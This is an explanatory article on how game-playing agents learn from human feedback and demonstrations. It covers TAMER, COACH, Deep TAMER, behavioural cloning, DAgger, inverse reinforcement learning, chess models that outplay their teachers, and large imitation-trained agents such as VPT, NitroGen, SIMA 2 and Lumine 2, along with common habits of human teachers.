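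The calculation works only if the agent and the trainer agree about when an action happens. Knox, Stone and Breazeal, in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, used TAMER on a wheeled robot and found that the robot took a moment to move visibly after choosing a new action. A reward could therefore go to the wrong action even if the trainer's timing was perfect, so they made each action last at least 1.5 seconds. Other sessions failed because the robot had lost track of an object that the trainer assumed it could see, so they added an alarm. A game character that has to finish one animation before starting the next could cause the same timing problem.

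People also reward and punish actions they expect but haven't yet seen. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) gives the example of an owner who shouts "No!" at a dog staring at a cupcake, to stop it from eating the cupcake. The paper also cites a study in which 15 of 18 people praised an agent in a virtual kitchen for objects it was facing but had never touched. TAMER applies feedback only to past actions, so a warning counts against whatever the agent did just before it.

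### The first TAMER trainers

In the 2009 experiments, nine people trained Tetris agents and nineteen trained Mountain Car agents, pressing one key to reward the agent and another to punish it. At least a quarter of each group couldn't program. The researchers told the trainers nothing about how the agent learned.

The Tetris trainers practised for two runs, and the researchers reported the third. By the third game of that run, the agents were clearing an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for agents that learned from the game alone:

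| Method | Lines at game 3 | Peak lines per game | Games to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

Human teaching gave the agents a very large early advantage, but the best autonomous method eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the agent any better. It is unclear from the experiment whether they had run out of useful judgements or the agent's simple model couldn't represent better play. A result of 66 lines also can't be assumed for any nine people chosen at random. In a later group of 27 trainers, eight had agents that stayed below ten lines.

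In Mountain Car, each person trained three agents for twenty episodes each, using the first agent as practice. Knox and Stone compared the agents with Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learned from the time taken to reach the goal. They tuned one version for fast learning over 3 episodes and another for results over 20. The average TAMER agent beat the first version throughout. It beat the second for the first five episodes, and then the two were about equal.

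An agent's performance depended on its trainer. Agents with the best five trainers consistently beat both versions of Sarsa(λ), while agents with the worst five did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 episodes. Some of that gap is probably luck, because the researchers picked the best and worst trainers using the same runs they then compared. A background in computer science didn't explain the gap, since the four trainers without one did as well as the other fifteen, or slightly better.

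TAMER needs a teacher who understands where a move leads, responds within about a second, and comments on what the agent has just done. It copes well when the teacher stops giving feedback. The teacher must also mean the same thing by +1 throughout. Zhang and colleagues describe the rating as depending on the quality of the action, not on the agent's current behavior. Knox, Fasel and Stone had already doubted that people rate this way, and recommended learning algorithms that can adapt as a person's ratings change.

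### Praise that fades

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people rate the same move differently depending on what the agent did before. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers scripted each dog's behaviour to be bad (walking through green), alright (taking a detour) or good (taking the shortest route that avoided green) for the first two episodes. In the third, every dog took the detour.

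Participants rated each step from −50 to 50. The first step of the detour averaged +9.8 among people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 among those whose dog had been alright and −10.8 among those whose dog had been good. The step was identical in each case, so a model that stores one rating for it can't match all three averages.

The researchers argue that people give feedback resembling the *advantage* of an action, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

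advantage = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its current policy. V(s), the value of the state, is the average of Q over the actions the agent might take, weighted by how often it takes each one. An action has a positive advantage if its expected return is above this average.

In an invented example, an agent can choose between three routes:

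| Route | Q | Beginner's choices | Beginner's advantage | Later choices | Later advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long detour | 0.2 | 80% | −0.10 | 10% | −0.59 |
| Short detour | 0.5 | 10% | +0.20 | 10% | −0.29 |
| Direct route | 0.9 | 10% | +0.60 | 80% | +0.11 |

The state is worth 0.30 to the beginner and 0.79 to the later agent. The short detour deserves praise at first because it beats the beginner's usual choice, but punishment later because the agent can then do better. The direct route is always the best choice, but the praise it deserves shrinks from 0.60 to 0.11 and reaches zero once the agent always takes it, so a teacher is right to stop praising a move the agent has mastered.

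The dog experiment supports part of this account. A dog that had always been alright was behaving as usual when it took the detour again, so the advantage of that step was zero, yet people gave it −18.3. They seem to have punished the dog for failing to improve as well. Ratings also varied a great deal within each group, and those for the alright and good dogs didn't differ reliably.

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm on this idea and called it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. An ordinary actor-critic agent has two parts: an actor, which is its policy, and a critic, which estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. In COACH, the person takes the critic's place. After feedback *f* on action *a*, the agent changes the policy's parameters θ by

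Δθ = α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, α is the step size, and ∇ log π is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback moves the policy in that direction, negative feedback moves it the opposite way, and no feedback leaves it unchanged. If a simple policy gives two actions equal probability, one +1 at a step size of 0.5 raises the chosen action's probability from 50% to about 62%, and one −1 lowers it to about 38%.

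Unlike TAMER, COACH doesn't try to predict the teacher's feedback, which matters when the teacher starts giving less praise. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a small robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards, and then to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward for this, it moved forward.

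Suppose, for example, that the model predicted 3 for staying and 2 for moving forward, and the teacher then gives a reward of 1 for staying. Because 1 is less than the predicted 3, a step size of 0.6 lowers the prediction for staying to 3 + 0.6 × (1 − 3) = 1.8, below the prediction for moving. The reward that the teacher meant as praise has acted as a punishment. In COACH, by contrast, any positive signal makes the action more likely.

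COACH handles delay by attributing feedback to what the agent was doing a fixed time earlier (0.2 seconds in the robot experiment) and, through an *eligibility trace*, to the actions before that. The trace is a running record of recent actions. Each action's influence is multiplied by a constant factor at every step, so it fades much like the sensitivity of the connections in Creatures. For ordinary feedback the factor was 0.95, and the robot took about 30 steps a second, so an action lost half its influence in a little under half a second. For a special reward of +4 the factor was 0.9999, so the influence took almost four minutes to halve, and a trainer could use this reward to reinforce a whole sequence of behaviour.

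The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in less than two minutes. With TAMER it learned three and failed at the two that required combining simpler lessons. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because one of the researchers did all the training and deliberately gave less praise over time. The comparison shows how COACH can perform when the trainer gives the kind of feedback it was designed for.

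The mathematical guarantees depend on a similar condition. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges if the teacher's feedback exactly equals the advantage. The proof relies on advantages averaging zero over the agent's own choices. In the table above, the beginner's advantages average 0.8 × −0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0. Later feedback therefore adds nothing, on average, to the credit of earlier actions still in the trace.

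Real teachers can't see the agent's policy and must estimate it from the agent's behavior. A teacher who takes over halfway through a session might praise a detour that the previous teacher had stopped praising, and COACH would strengthen it. COACH would also strengthen adequate play if a generous teacher kept praising it. The method works with a teacher whose standards rise, but only if they rise as fast as the agent improves.

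### Learning from the screen

The original TAMER and COACH agents used features that researchers designed by hand. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced TAMER's weighted sum with a deep neural network, so that an agent could learn to play the Atari game Bowling from the screen image.

Two successive screens contain 51,200 numbers, far too many for a network to learn to interpret from one person's key presses. Before any teaching, the researchers therefore used screens from random play to train part of the network to compress each pair into 100 numbers and reconstruct the screens from them. The teacher's feedback trained only the small network that predicted rewards from those 100 numbers.

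The agent also stored each signal with the actions from 0.2 to 4 seconds before it, and trained on these stored signals repeatedly. It updated its model immediately after each new signal, and also updated it from the store every 10 time steps, while trainers gave a signal about every 25. A 15-minute session produced about 1,000 signals. Reusing them lets an agent learn more from a person's limited time, but it also repeats the mistaken signals.

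Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised training for ten minutes, and then trained an agent for fifteen. Six of the nine agents beat their trainers' scores, and the other three matched them. On average, the agents overtook their trainers after seven minutes and a professional game tester by the end. Five other people trained agents with the original TAMER on the same screens, and those agents learned nothing useful. Deep reinforcement learning methods of the time scored between 35 and 70 out of 270 after days of training on the game's score.

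This was good evidence that people can teach a game better than they play it, at least a game like Bowling. It is weaker evidence of superhuman skill, because the trainers' own scores came from just two games. Bowling also suits this kind of teaching because the score comes only after the ball has rolled down the lane, but a person watching can tell much sooner whether the throw is good.

Researchers soon gave COACH a neural network too. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues trained agents to complete tasks in Minecraft from the screen in 10 to 15 minutes (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, 2019). The theory calls for choosing actions at random according to the policy, but they had the agent always take its most probable action because a trainer can't sensibly judge an agent that keeps mixing actions. They also criticised the Deep TAMER paper for not reporting how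 many signals trainers needed in total to teach the desired behaviour.

Later work started from Deep TAMER but considered its evidence thin. In *CREW*, Zhang, Ji and Chen (2024) point out that most studies of people working with AI agents had involved fewer than ten people, often the researchers themselves. They built a platform and used it to study 50 people in a week. Its tasks include hide-and-seek, searching a maze for treasure, and a version of Bowling, which they describe as the simplest. In this version, the agent decides once per roll where to release the ball, and when and which way to steer it.

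Researchers have not settled how an agent should interpret human feedback. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the central theoretical contribution of this research is the recognition that human feedback isn't ordinary reward. But *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) reports that treating live feedback directly as reward, as a recent method called GUIDE does, can give better results in difficult visual tasks. *Pref-GUIDE* itself converts live ratings into comparisons between moments close together in time, because a teacher's standards are unlikely to change much within a few seconds.

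### Combining the teacher with the score

The Tetris results suggest using a person's feedback to give the agent a fast start and the game's score to train it after that. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) describes human feedback as rich in information "yet flawed" and environment reward as "poor yet flawless". A person can tell the agent at once that a move was bad, but makes mistakes, gets bored and often has low standards. The score defines success exactly but may not change for a long time.

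Simply adding the two together raises problems. Knox, Fasel and Stone had argued that the agent then can't treat human feedback as a direct judgment of an action, which is the main advantage of such feedback. The designer also has to decide how many points a stroke is worth, and the right number may differ for every game and teacher.

Knox and Stone tried eight ways of combining them in Mountain Car. They took two finished TAMER models, one from an average trainer and one from the best of the nineteen, and used each to guide a Sarsa(λ) agent that was learning from environment reward. The most effective method left the agent's own value estimates alone and influenced only its choice of action:

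choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) + weight × Ĥ(s, a)

The weight on the human model's predictions shrank by 2% after every episode, which gave the agent time to find out whether the teacher was right before the teacher's influence faded. Suppose the agent has learned from the score that Q = 0.5 for accelerating right and 0.3 for accelerating left, while the human model predicts −0.1 for right and 0.4 for left. With a weight of 1, the totals are 0.4 for right and 0.7 for left, so the agent follows the teacher and accelerates left. If the estimates stay the same, it switches to accelerating right after about 46 episodes, when the weight has fallen below 0.4.

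Two other successful methods also let the teacher's influence fade. In one, the agent took TAMER's choice with a shrinking probability, and the other added a shrinking amount of predicted human reward to the environment reward. Methods that built the teacher's opinion into the agent's initial value estimates, or changed the inputs or actions it learned about, generally did worse. With the average trainer's model, several combinations beat both the TAMER agent and Sarsa(λ) alone. Most of these still beat Sarsa(λ) when it had twice as many episodes. With the best trainer's model, only the two methods that influenced just the choice of action beat the TAMER agent over the whole run.

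The agent's initial estimates of how good each action is also mattered. Designers often make these estimates optimistic so that the agent will try everything, since experience can then only lower them. When a teacher steered such an agent towards good actions, the estimates for those actions fell below those for untried ones, and the agent gradually stopped following the teacher's advice. Pessimistic initial estimates worked better because the estimates for recommended actions could rise above the rest.

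These results come from one simple task and two teachers, and Knox and Stone reported each method at the best of several settings, so the exact ranking may not carry over to other games. In the general approach, the teacher only has to be more helpful than random exploration at the start. After that, the score can correct the teacher's mistakes, but it also overrides anything the teacher wanted that the score doesn't measure. If a player taught a racing driver to wave at the crowd before every corner, the habit would disappear as the weight on the player's feedback shrank, because waving takes time.

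## How does an agent learn by copying human players?

An agent that learns from a recording of a person playing has examples of what to do from the start, whereas an agent that learns from praise has to play badly before anyone can correct it. The leash in Black & White and the Drivatars in Forza both relied on copying players. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, in which the agent learns to predict the player's moves.

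### Predicting the player's next move

The agent's policy gives every possible action a probability. Training adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, by minimising a *loss*, or measure of error:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

N is the number of recorded moves, and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability the policy gives to aᵢ, the action the player took in situation sᵢ. The loss is zero if the policy gives every recorded move a probability of 1, and it grows as these probabilities fall.

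Suppose ten players of the food game reach the same square next to the pit. Eight go round the pit and two walk into it. The clone with the lowest loss copies these proportions, so it walks into the pit one time in five. Its loss is 0.50 (using natural logarithms), compared with 0.64 for a policy that goes round the pit 95% of the time. A policy that always goes round has an infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to something that two players did.

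The loss doesn't include food, pits or the score, so the clone can't detect that two of its ten teachers made a mistake. But cloning doesn't require a reward or any practice in the game, and the agent can learn from recordings that people made years ago for other reasons.

### Small errors that grow

The loss measures how well the clone predicts the players' moves in situations the players reached. Once the clone is playing, its own moves determine which situation comes next. If it steers slightly wide on a bend, it sees a view of the track that the players never saw, so its next prediction is less reliable and may take it further off course.

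Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. If an episode lasts T moves, each costing at most 1, and the clone departs from the teacher's choice with probability ε in the situations the teacher reached, then

extra cost ≤ T² × ε

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal explanation for the square. Suppose that the clone is completely lost after its first mistake. The probability that this mistake comes on move t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it costs all the remaining T − t + 1 moves. A longer episode gives the clone more chances to go wrong and more moves to lose when it does. For a clone that makes a first mistake once in 1,000 moves, the averages are:

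| Moves in the episode | Moves lost if the clone never recovers | Moves lost if each mistake costs one move |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 |

More recordings of the same kind may not help. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a simple controller to copy a person's steering on laps of a floating track in the racing game Super Tux Kart. The controller kept falling off the track however many laps they added, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover.

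They saw the same problem in Super Mario Bros., where the teacher was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The program always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The clone sometimes got stuck against an obstacle because its teacher had never been in that position. A teacher that makes no mistakes can therefore fail to show how to recover from them, which a less skilled teacher might have done.

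### Asking the teacher about the agent's own situations

Ross and colleagues' solution was to let the agent get into trouble and then ask the teacher what to do. Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. The teacher plays, and the agent trains on the recording.
2. The agent plays, and the program records the situations it reaches.
3. The teacher gives the action they would have taken in each of those situations.
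4. The program adds these answers to all the earlier data, and the agent trains again on everything.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat.

On the floating track, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 situations. The agent almost never fell off after five rounds, and never after fifteen. In Super Mario Bros., the best version travelled an average of 3,030 units in stages about 4,250 units long.

With DAgger, the bound on the agent's extra loss becomes roughly u × T × ε, so it grows with the episode length T instead of T². The error rate ε is measured in situations the agent itself reaches, and u is the most the agent can lose from one wrong move if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If the teacher can always get back on course within three moves, an agent that errs once in 1,000 moves loses about three moves in a 1,000-move episode. But if a single mistake is fatal, as with the pit, u can be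 as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before.

DAgger also requires much more of the teacher than learning from recorded play does. The teacher has to be available throughout training and say what they would do in situations they might never have got into, often without holding the controls. Someone who drives well by habit may not be good at this.

Later theory is more favorable to plain cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that with the logarithmic loss above, cloning can succeed with a number of recordings that grows only in proportion to the length of the episode. This requires a teacher who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a clone that applies one rule throughout the episode and can represent the teacher's rule. Under these conditions, DAgger and similar methods can't improve on cloning without further assumptions.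 In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clones did no worse in longer episodes.

Teachers who vary their choices are harder to copy. Foster and colleagues proved that growth with the square of the game's length is then unavoidable in the worst case, although a clone can still avoid it if mistakes are recoverable. When a developer pools recordings from players with different fixed habits, the group looks like one inconsistent teacher and is also harder to copy.

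### Inferring the goal behind the play

Suppose a player walks round the pit to reach the food. A clone of that player learns which way to turn in each square, but if the food moves, those turns lead to the wrong place. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain the player's choices, such as a positive reward for food and a negative one for the pit. The agent then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise that reward, and can find a route that nobody demonstrated.

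Many different rewards can explain the same play. If every outcome were worth zero, any behaviour would be equally sensible, so zero reward explains everything. The designer therefore needs an assumption about how players choose. A common one is that they prefer better actions but sometimes make mistakes, with

probability of action a ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

As before, Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in situation s. The number β represents the player's skill. At β = 0 the player chooses at random, and at a very high β the player almost always picks the best action.

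Eight of the ten players next to the pit went round it, so under this formula β times the difference in value between the two moves is log 4, or about 1.39. If the designer assumes β = 2, going round is better by 0.69, and if the designer assumes β = 5, by only 0.28. Either way, an agent that maximises the inferred reward always goes round the pit, whereas the clone walks into it one time in five.

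The strength of the inferred preference matters when the agent has to weigh it against other goals. An agent with the 0.28 estimate would risk the pit for a smaller gain, because the designer overestimated the players' skill and so read some of their mistakes as indifference. If most of the players had walked into the pit because they couldn't see it, the agent would infer that they wanted to fall in, and would look for the pit itself.

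Inverse reinforcement learning also takes more computation than cloning, because the agent usually has to solve the game, perhaps many times, to check whether a proposed reward explains how the humans played. Most recent agents that learn from thousands of hours of recordings start with cloning.

### Left, right or straight into the obstacle

A clone can fail even if none of its teachers made a mistake. Imagine a rock in the middle of a racetrack. Half the players pass it on the left, with the steering at −0.8, and the other half pass it on the right, at +0.8. The agent outputs a single steering value and minimises the squared difference from the recordings, as Ross and colleagues' controller did in Super Tux Kart. Steering left gives an average squared error of

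½ × 0² + ½ × 1.6² = 1.28

Steering straight ahead gives a mean squared error of 0.8² = 0.64, so the clone drives into the rock, which every player avoided. Even if 70% of players go left, the best single steering value is −0.32, which may not be enough to miss the rock.

The usual solution is to have the agent predict a probability for each of several options instead of one average value. It then gives about 50% each to left and right, and almost nothing to straight ahead. But an agent that makes a new choice several times a second may switch between left and right and still hit the rock. The danger is greatest at the start, because once the agent is clearly on one side, it will usually copy the players who passed on that side and stay there.

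*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026), a model from the chip company Nvidia and several universities, deals with both problems. It generates 16 controller inputs at a time, starting from random noise and gradually turning it into a sequence of actions. Different noise can lead to different sequences, so the model can represent both "left" and "right" without blending them. Planning 16 inputs together also made its behaviour more consistent over time.

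### When mistakes cancel out

When the agent has a probability for each action, the designer can decide how it chooses among them. It can take each action as often as the players did, or always take the most common one. In the pit example, an agent that always takes the most common action never falls in, even though a fifth of its teachers did.

Many programs use a setting called *temperature*, written τ, to control how strongly the agent favors the most probable move. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 50% of players choose the best move, 30% choose a second and 20% choose a third. At a temperature of 1, the agent copies these proportions. At 0.5, it chooses the best move 66% of the time, and at 0.1 more than 99% of the time.

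An agent that chooses each action as often as its human teachers do can't be better than the best of them, at least if every teacher contributes equally in every situation, because its play is an average of theirs. If the agent instead always takes the most common action, the teachers are in effect voting on each move. If they each make different mistakes, the votes for wrong moves are split, so the right move can win with much less than half of the votes.

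Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using a small language model and simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and got the rest wrong at random. With 100 such experts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. This worked because the model chose the most probable answer each time, and the wrong answers were too scattered for any one of them to outnumber the right one.

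Those experts made mistakes independently because the researchers had programmed them to. Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions. If 70% of beginners fall for the same trap, an agent that copies moves in the same proportions falls for it 70% of the time, but one that takes the most common action falls for it every time. Taking the most common action also removes good moves that only a few players know. And in a game with several sound plans, the most common moves from one moment to the next may belong to different plans.

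Cloning can lose unusual skills even without a vote. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) examined clones of people in a card game where partners hint at each other's cards. The clones learned conventions that people shared with other kinds of player, but not those specific to people. For example, they sometimes played a card that nobody had hinted at, as people do, but not in the situations where people do it. A control clone trained the same way on a different source of play closely reproduced that source's conventions, so a shortage of data doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

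### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

Chess is a good game for testing whether a clone can beat its teachers, because millions of players have reliable ratings. On the website Lichess, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about three-quarters of the points from their games.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models on Lichess games from January to October 2023. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in a written list of moves, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

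At a temperature of 0.001, where the models almost always chose the most probable move, the results were:

| Highest-rated player in the training games | Model's approximate rating | Better than all its teachers? |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1450 to 1500 | Yes |
| 1300 | 1500 | Yes |
| 1500 | No significant gain over 1500 | No |

The first model's advantage is large, since a player rated 1450 can expect to score about 93% against one rated 1000. But the models beat their teachers only at low temperatures. At a temperature of 1, they reproduced the players' blunders as well as their good moves.

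Lowering the temperature helped mainly in a few positions. In games by the model that learned from players rated up to 1000, it raised the average estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%, but in some positions the gain was more than five percentage points. This fits the idea of a vote, because a weak player may play reasonably for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder. If other players blunder in different positions, the clone can avoid nearly all of the blunders.

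Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its teachers were too alike. They measured how much the players' choices varied in common positions and found the least variety in games by players rated up to 1500. A player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but random mistakes don't fully explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. Players rated 1500 also lack some of the same knowledge, and a vote among them can't supply it.

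That explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models. The measure of variety also covers mainly openings and endgames, because most positions in the middle of a game occur only once. All three models reached about the same strength, so a limit in the models themselves could have contributed. The researchers say their result shows the removal of errors, not the discovery of ideas that a human expert couldn't have had.

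Chess also suits voting unusually well, because everyone starts from the same position, each move is a separate choice, and there were about a billion games to learn from. A dozen players in a large 3D world might never stand in the same place facing the same way, so the agent would have to work out which situations were similar enough for the players' actions to count as votes on the same choice.

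### Choosing whose play to copy

A developer who knows how good the players are can copy only the good ones, or only those at a chosen level. Each version of Maia, a family of chess programs, copies players in one narrow rating band, such as 1100 to 1200 or 1900 to 2000. This gives people an opponent that makes mistakes typical of that level.

Another option is to keep everyone's recordings and label each one with the player's rating. The agent then learns how players' moves depend on both the situation and the rating, and the developer asks it to play like someone with a high rating. Weak players can still teach it how the controls work and what the game looks like. If the developer asks for a rating above any in the data, the agent's moves are a guess, because it has no examples from such players.

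Excluding weak players has drawbacks too. The Mario clone did worse because its teacher never got stuck, and recordings of less skilled players would contain more examples of getting unstuck. The chess results suggest that players in a narrower group may also share more mistakes.

Recordings can over-represent weak players without anyone intending it. Abreu and colleagues show that a model can outperform all of its sources if people contribute most on the subjects they know best. In games, people can easily contribute most where they are least skilled. A beginner who needs twenty attempts at a jump records twenty attempts, while an expert who clears it first time records one. If the developer keeps every attempt, the beginner supplies 20 of the 21 examples, but keeping only successful jumps would leave one from each player.

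### From Minecraft videos to whole games

Video sites hold far more recorded play than any developer could pay for, but most videos don't show which buttons the player pressed. For Video PreTraining (VPT), in 2022, OpenAI paid contractors to play Minecraft while a program recorded their screens and inputs. About 2,000 hours of these recordings were enough to train a model to infer the input at each moment from the frames before and after it. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the input's effect, such as the character leaving the ground after a jump. OpenAI used that model to label 70,000 hours of online video, then trained an agent to copy the labelled play. After further training with reinforcement learning, the agent could sometimes make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a long series of steps.

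PlayGround.ru's *Команда из четырех ИИ-агентов Gemini 4 Argon полностью прошла Minecraft* reports that a team of four agents using Google's Gemini 4 has since finished Minecraft in 27 hours without human help. But VPT's labelling method is still in use. In *MOBA-VL* (2026), researchers recorded about 1,000 minutes of people playing the battle game Honor of Kings and used the recordings to train a model that labelled 24 hours of livestreams. All the players controlled the same hero, so an agent that copied them would have no examples of how to play another hero.

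NitroGen gets its labels, the buttons that players pressed, from gameplay videos. Some players add a picture of a controller to their videos that lights up as they press buttons, a practice originally found mostly among people who try to finish games as fast as possible. Magne and colleagues collected 71,000 hours of such videos from 818 people, an average of 87 hours each, and trained a program to identify the button presses from the picture, which it did with 96% accuracy. They then hid the picture from the agent, which could otherwise have learned to read the button presses from it instead of watching the game.

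The researchers sought out both expert and casual players, and they filtered the recordings by activity rather than skill. They kept only stretches in which the player was pressing something at least half the time, because an agent trained on all the recordings was idle too often. The filter could therefore remove footage of an expert waiting for the right moment to strike and keep footage of a beginner pressing buttons constantly. About 40,000 hours remained, across more than 1,000 games.

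The resulting agent could complete some short tasks in a range of games without extra training. After further training on 30 hours of recordings from an unfamiliar action role-playing game, it succeeded at combat tasks 52% more often than a model trained on those recordings alone, but only 5% more often at tasks specific to that game. NitroGen sees one frame at a time and can't plan far ahead, so much of what it has copied is quick reactions.

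Google DeepMind chose its teachers more carefully for SIMA 2, an agent that follows instructions in 3D games. The company paid people to play after a guided tutorial (SIMA Team, 2025, *SIMA 2*). Some played freely and described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. Instructions can resolve conflicts between demonstrations, because "go left of the rock" and "go right of the rock" are different tasks. The team used several automatic measures to filter out low-quality play, and included some examples of doing nothing so that the agent would stop when it had finished.

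SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate and came close to that of experienced players in the games it trained on, though it remained weaker at combat. Most of its game data was human play, but imitation wasn't the only reason for the improvement, since SIMA 2 is also built on a Gemini language model and had reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. The language model alone can't explain the result, because the same type of Gemini model succeeded at only 3.2% of tasks without game training. SIMA 2 then improved in a game it had never seen by practising tasks while another Gemini model scored its attempts. On some tasks it scored higher than the human examples, so an agent that can practise this way no longer depends entirely on how well its teachers played.

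Corrections of the kind DAgger collects are still rare in the largest datasets. According to *Cortex* (2026), the developers of another game-playing model, Pixels to Play, released more than 8,300 hours of recorded human play, and corrections made up less than 1% of the model's labelled training data. Collecting corrections requires a person to watch the agent fail, whereas ordinary recordings are a by-product of people playing for fun. *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data* (Dina, 2026) describes a start-up with access to two billion video game clips a year. People presumably save clips of their most impressive or funniest moments, so the clips may not represent normal play.

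An agent trained by imitation at this scale can now play through an entire commercial game. *Lumine 2* (Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that learned from over 10,000 hours of play across 134 games, using only the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. It finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours. *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives the average player's time as about 27 hours. The agent also finished the story of the game's expansion, which wasn't in its training data. Small steering errors evidently don't have to ruin a session of hundreds of thousands of actions. The researchers found that the agent's recurring failures came mostly from difficulty remembering what had happened and learning from it during play, and no longer from handling the controls.

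## What happens when a teacher is unskilled or inconsistent?

One player's bad habits may hardly matter when a developer pools recordings from thousands of players, but an agent with a single live teacher has nobody else to learn from. Some teaching habits are so common that a designer should expect them from almost anyone, including people who understand the task well.

### Praising too much and too early

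In the game Sophie's Kitchen, a person trains a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. She has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to play. They couldn't tell Sophie what to do, but could drag the mouse to send her a reward between −1 and 1. The instructions said that clicking on an object first would tell Sophie the reward was about that object. But Sophie was an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, and a reward had the same effect on her whatever the person clicked on.

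The clicks showed that many players used rewards to tell Sophie what to do next. The instructions described the messages as feedback, so a message about an object should have concerned the one Sophie had just used. For 8 of the 18 players, fewer than half of these messages did. In the clearest case, 15 players gave a reward for an empty bowl or tray on the shelf. They had no reason to praise Sophie for leaving it there, so the reward could only mean "use this next".

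Like TAMER, the first version of Sophie applied rewards only to the past, so she treated this advice as feedback on what she had already done. In a companion paper also titled *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed Sophie so that she could use guidance about what to do next. In a second study with human teachers, she learned significantly better on several measures. So some of the apparently bad teaching was useful information that the first version of Sophie could not use.

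The players also preferred praise to punishment. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive. Most players already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly, so the preference was not just a response to her improvement, as the researchers had first suspected. Several players said they thought she would learn better from praise. Others may have given up on punishment because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to it.

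The harm depends on whether teachers praise bad moves or ignore them. Suppose half of an agent's moves are good and the teacher responds to every move, praising 70% of them. At least one response in five must then be praise for a bad move. But if the teacher ignores some of the bad moves, 70% of the responses can be praise without any of the feedback being false. Ignoring those moves only slows the agent in learning what to avoid.

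### Rewards as messages

Knox and Stone's trainers created loops in which an agent could collect praise forever, perhaps through carelessness, or perhaps because of what people think a reward is. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) compared two ways a teacher may see a reward, as an incentive that the learner will try to get more of or as a message meaning "that was right". Only a learner that treats rewards as incentives gets stuck in the loops.

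In the first experiment, 39 people trained virtual dogs on a grid of nine squares. A path ran along two edges to a house, and the other four squares were a garden that the dogs had to avoid. Each person rated all 24 possible moves, on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. They also judged whether a dog would prefer mixtures, such as two scoldings followed by two lots of praise, to getting nothing. For 36 of the 39, the ratings contained at least one loop of moves, ending where it began, that a dog would enjoy according to that person's own judgments.

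Their ratings averaged −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, so these people didn't favour praise. They had to rate every move, including many bad ones, whereas Sophie's teachers could choose when to respond. This suggests that much of the usual bias towards praise comes from people saying nothing about bad moves.

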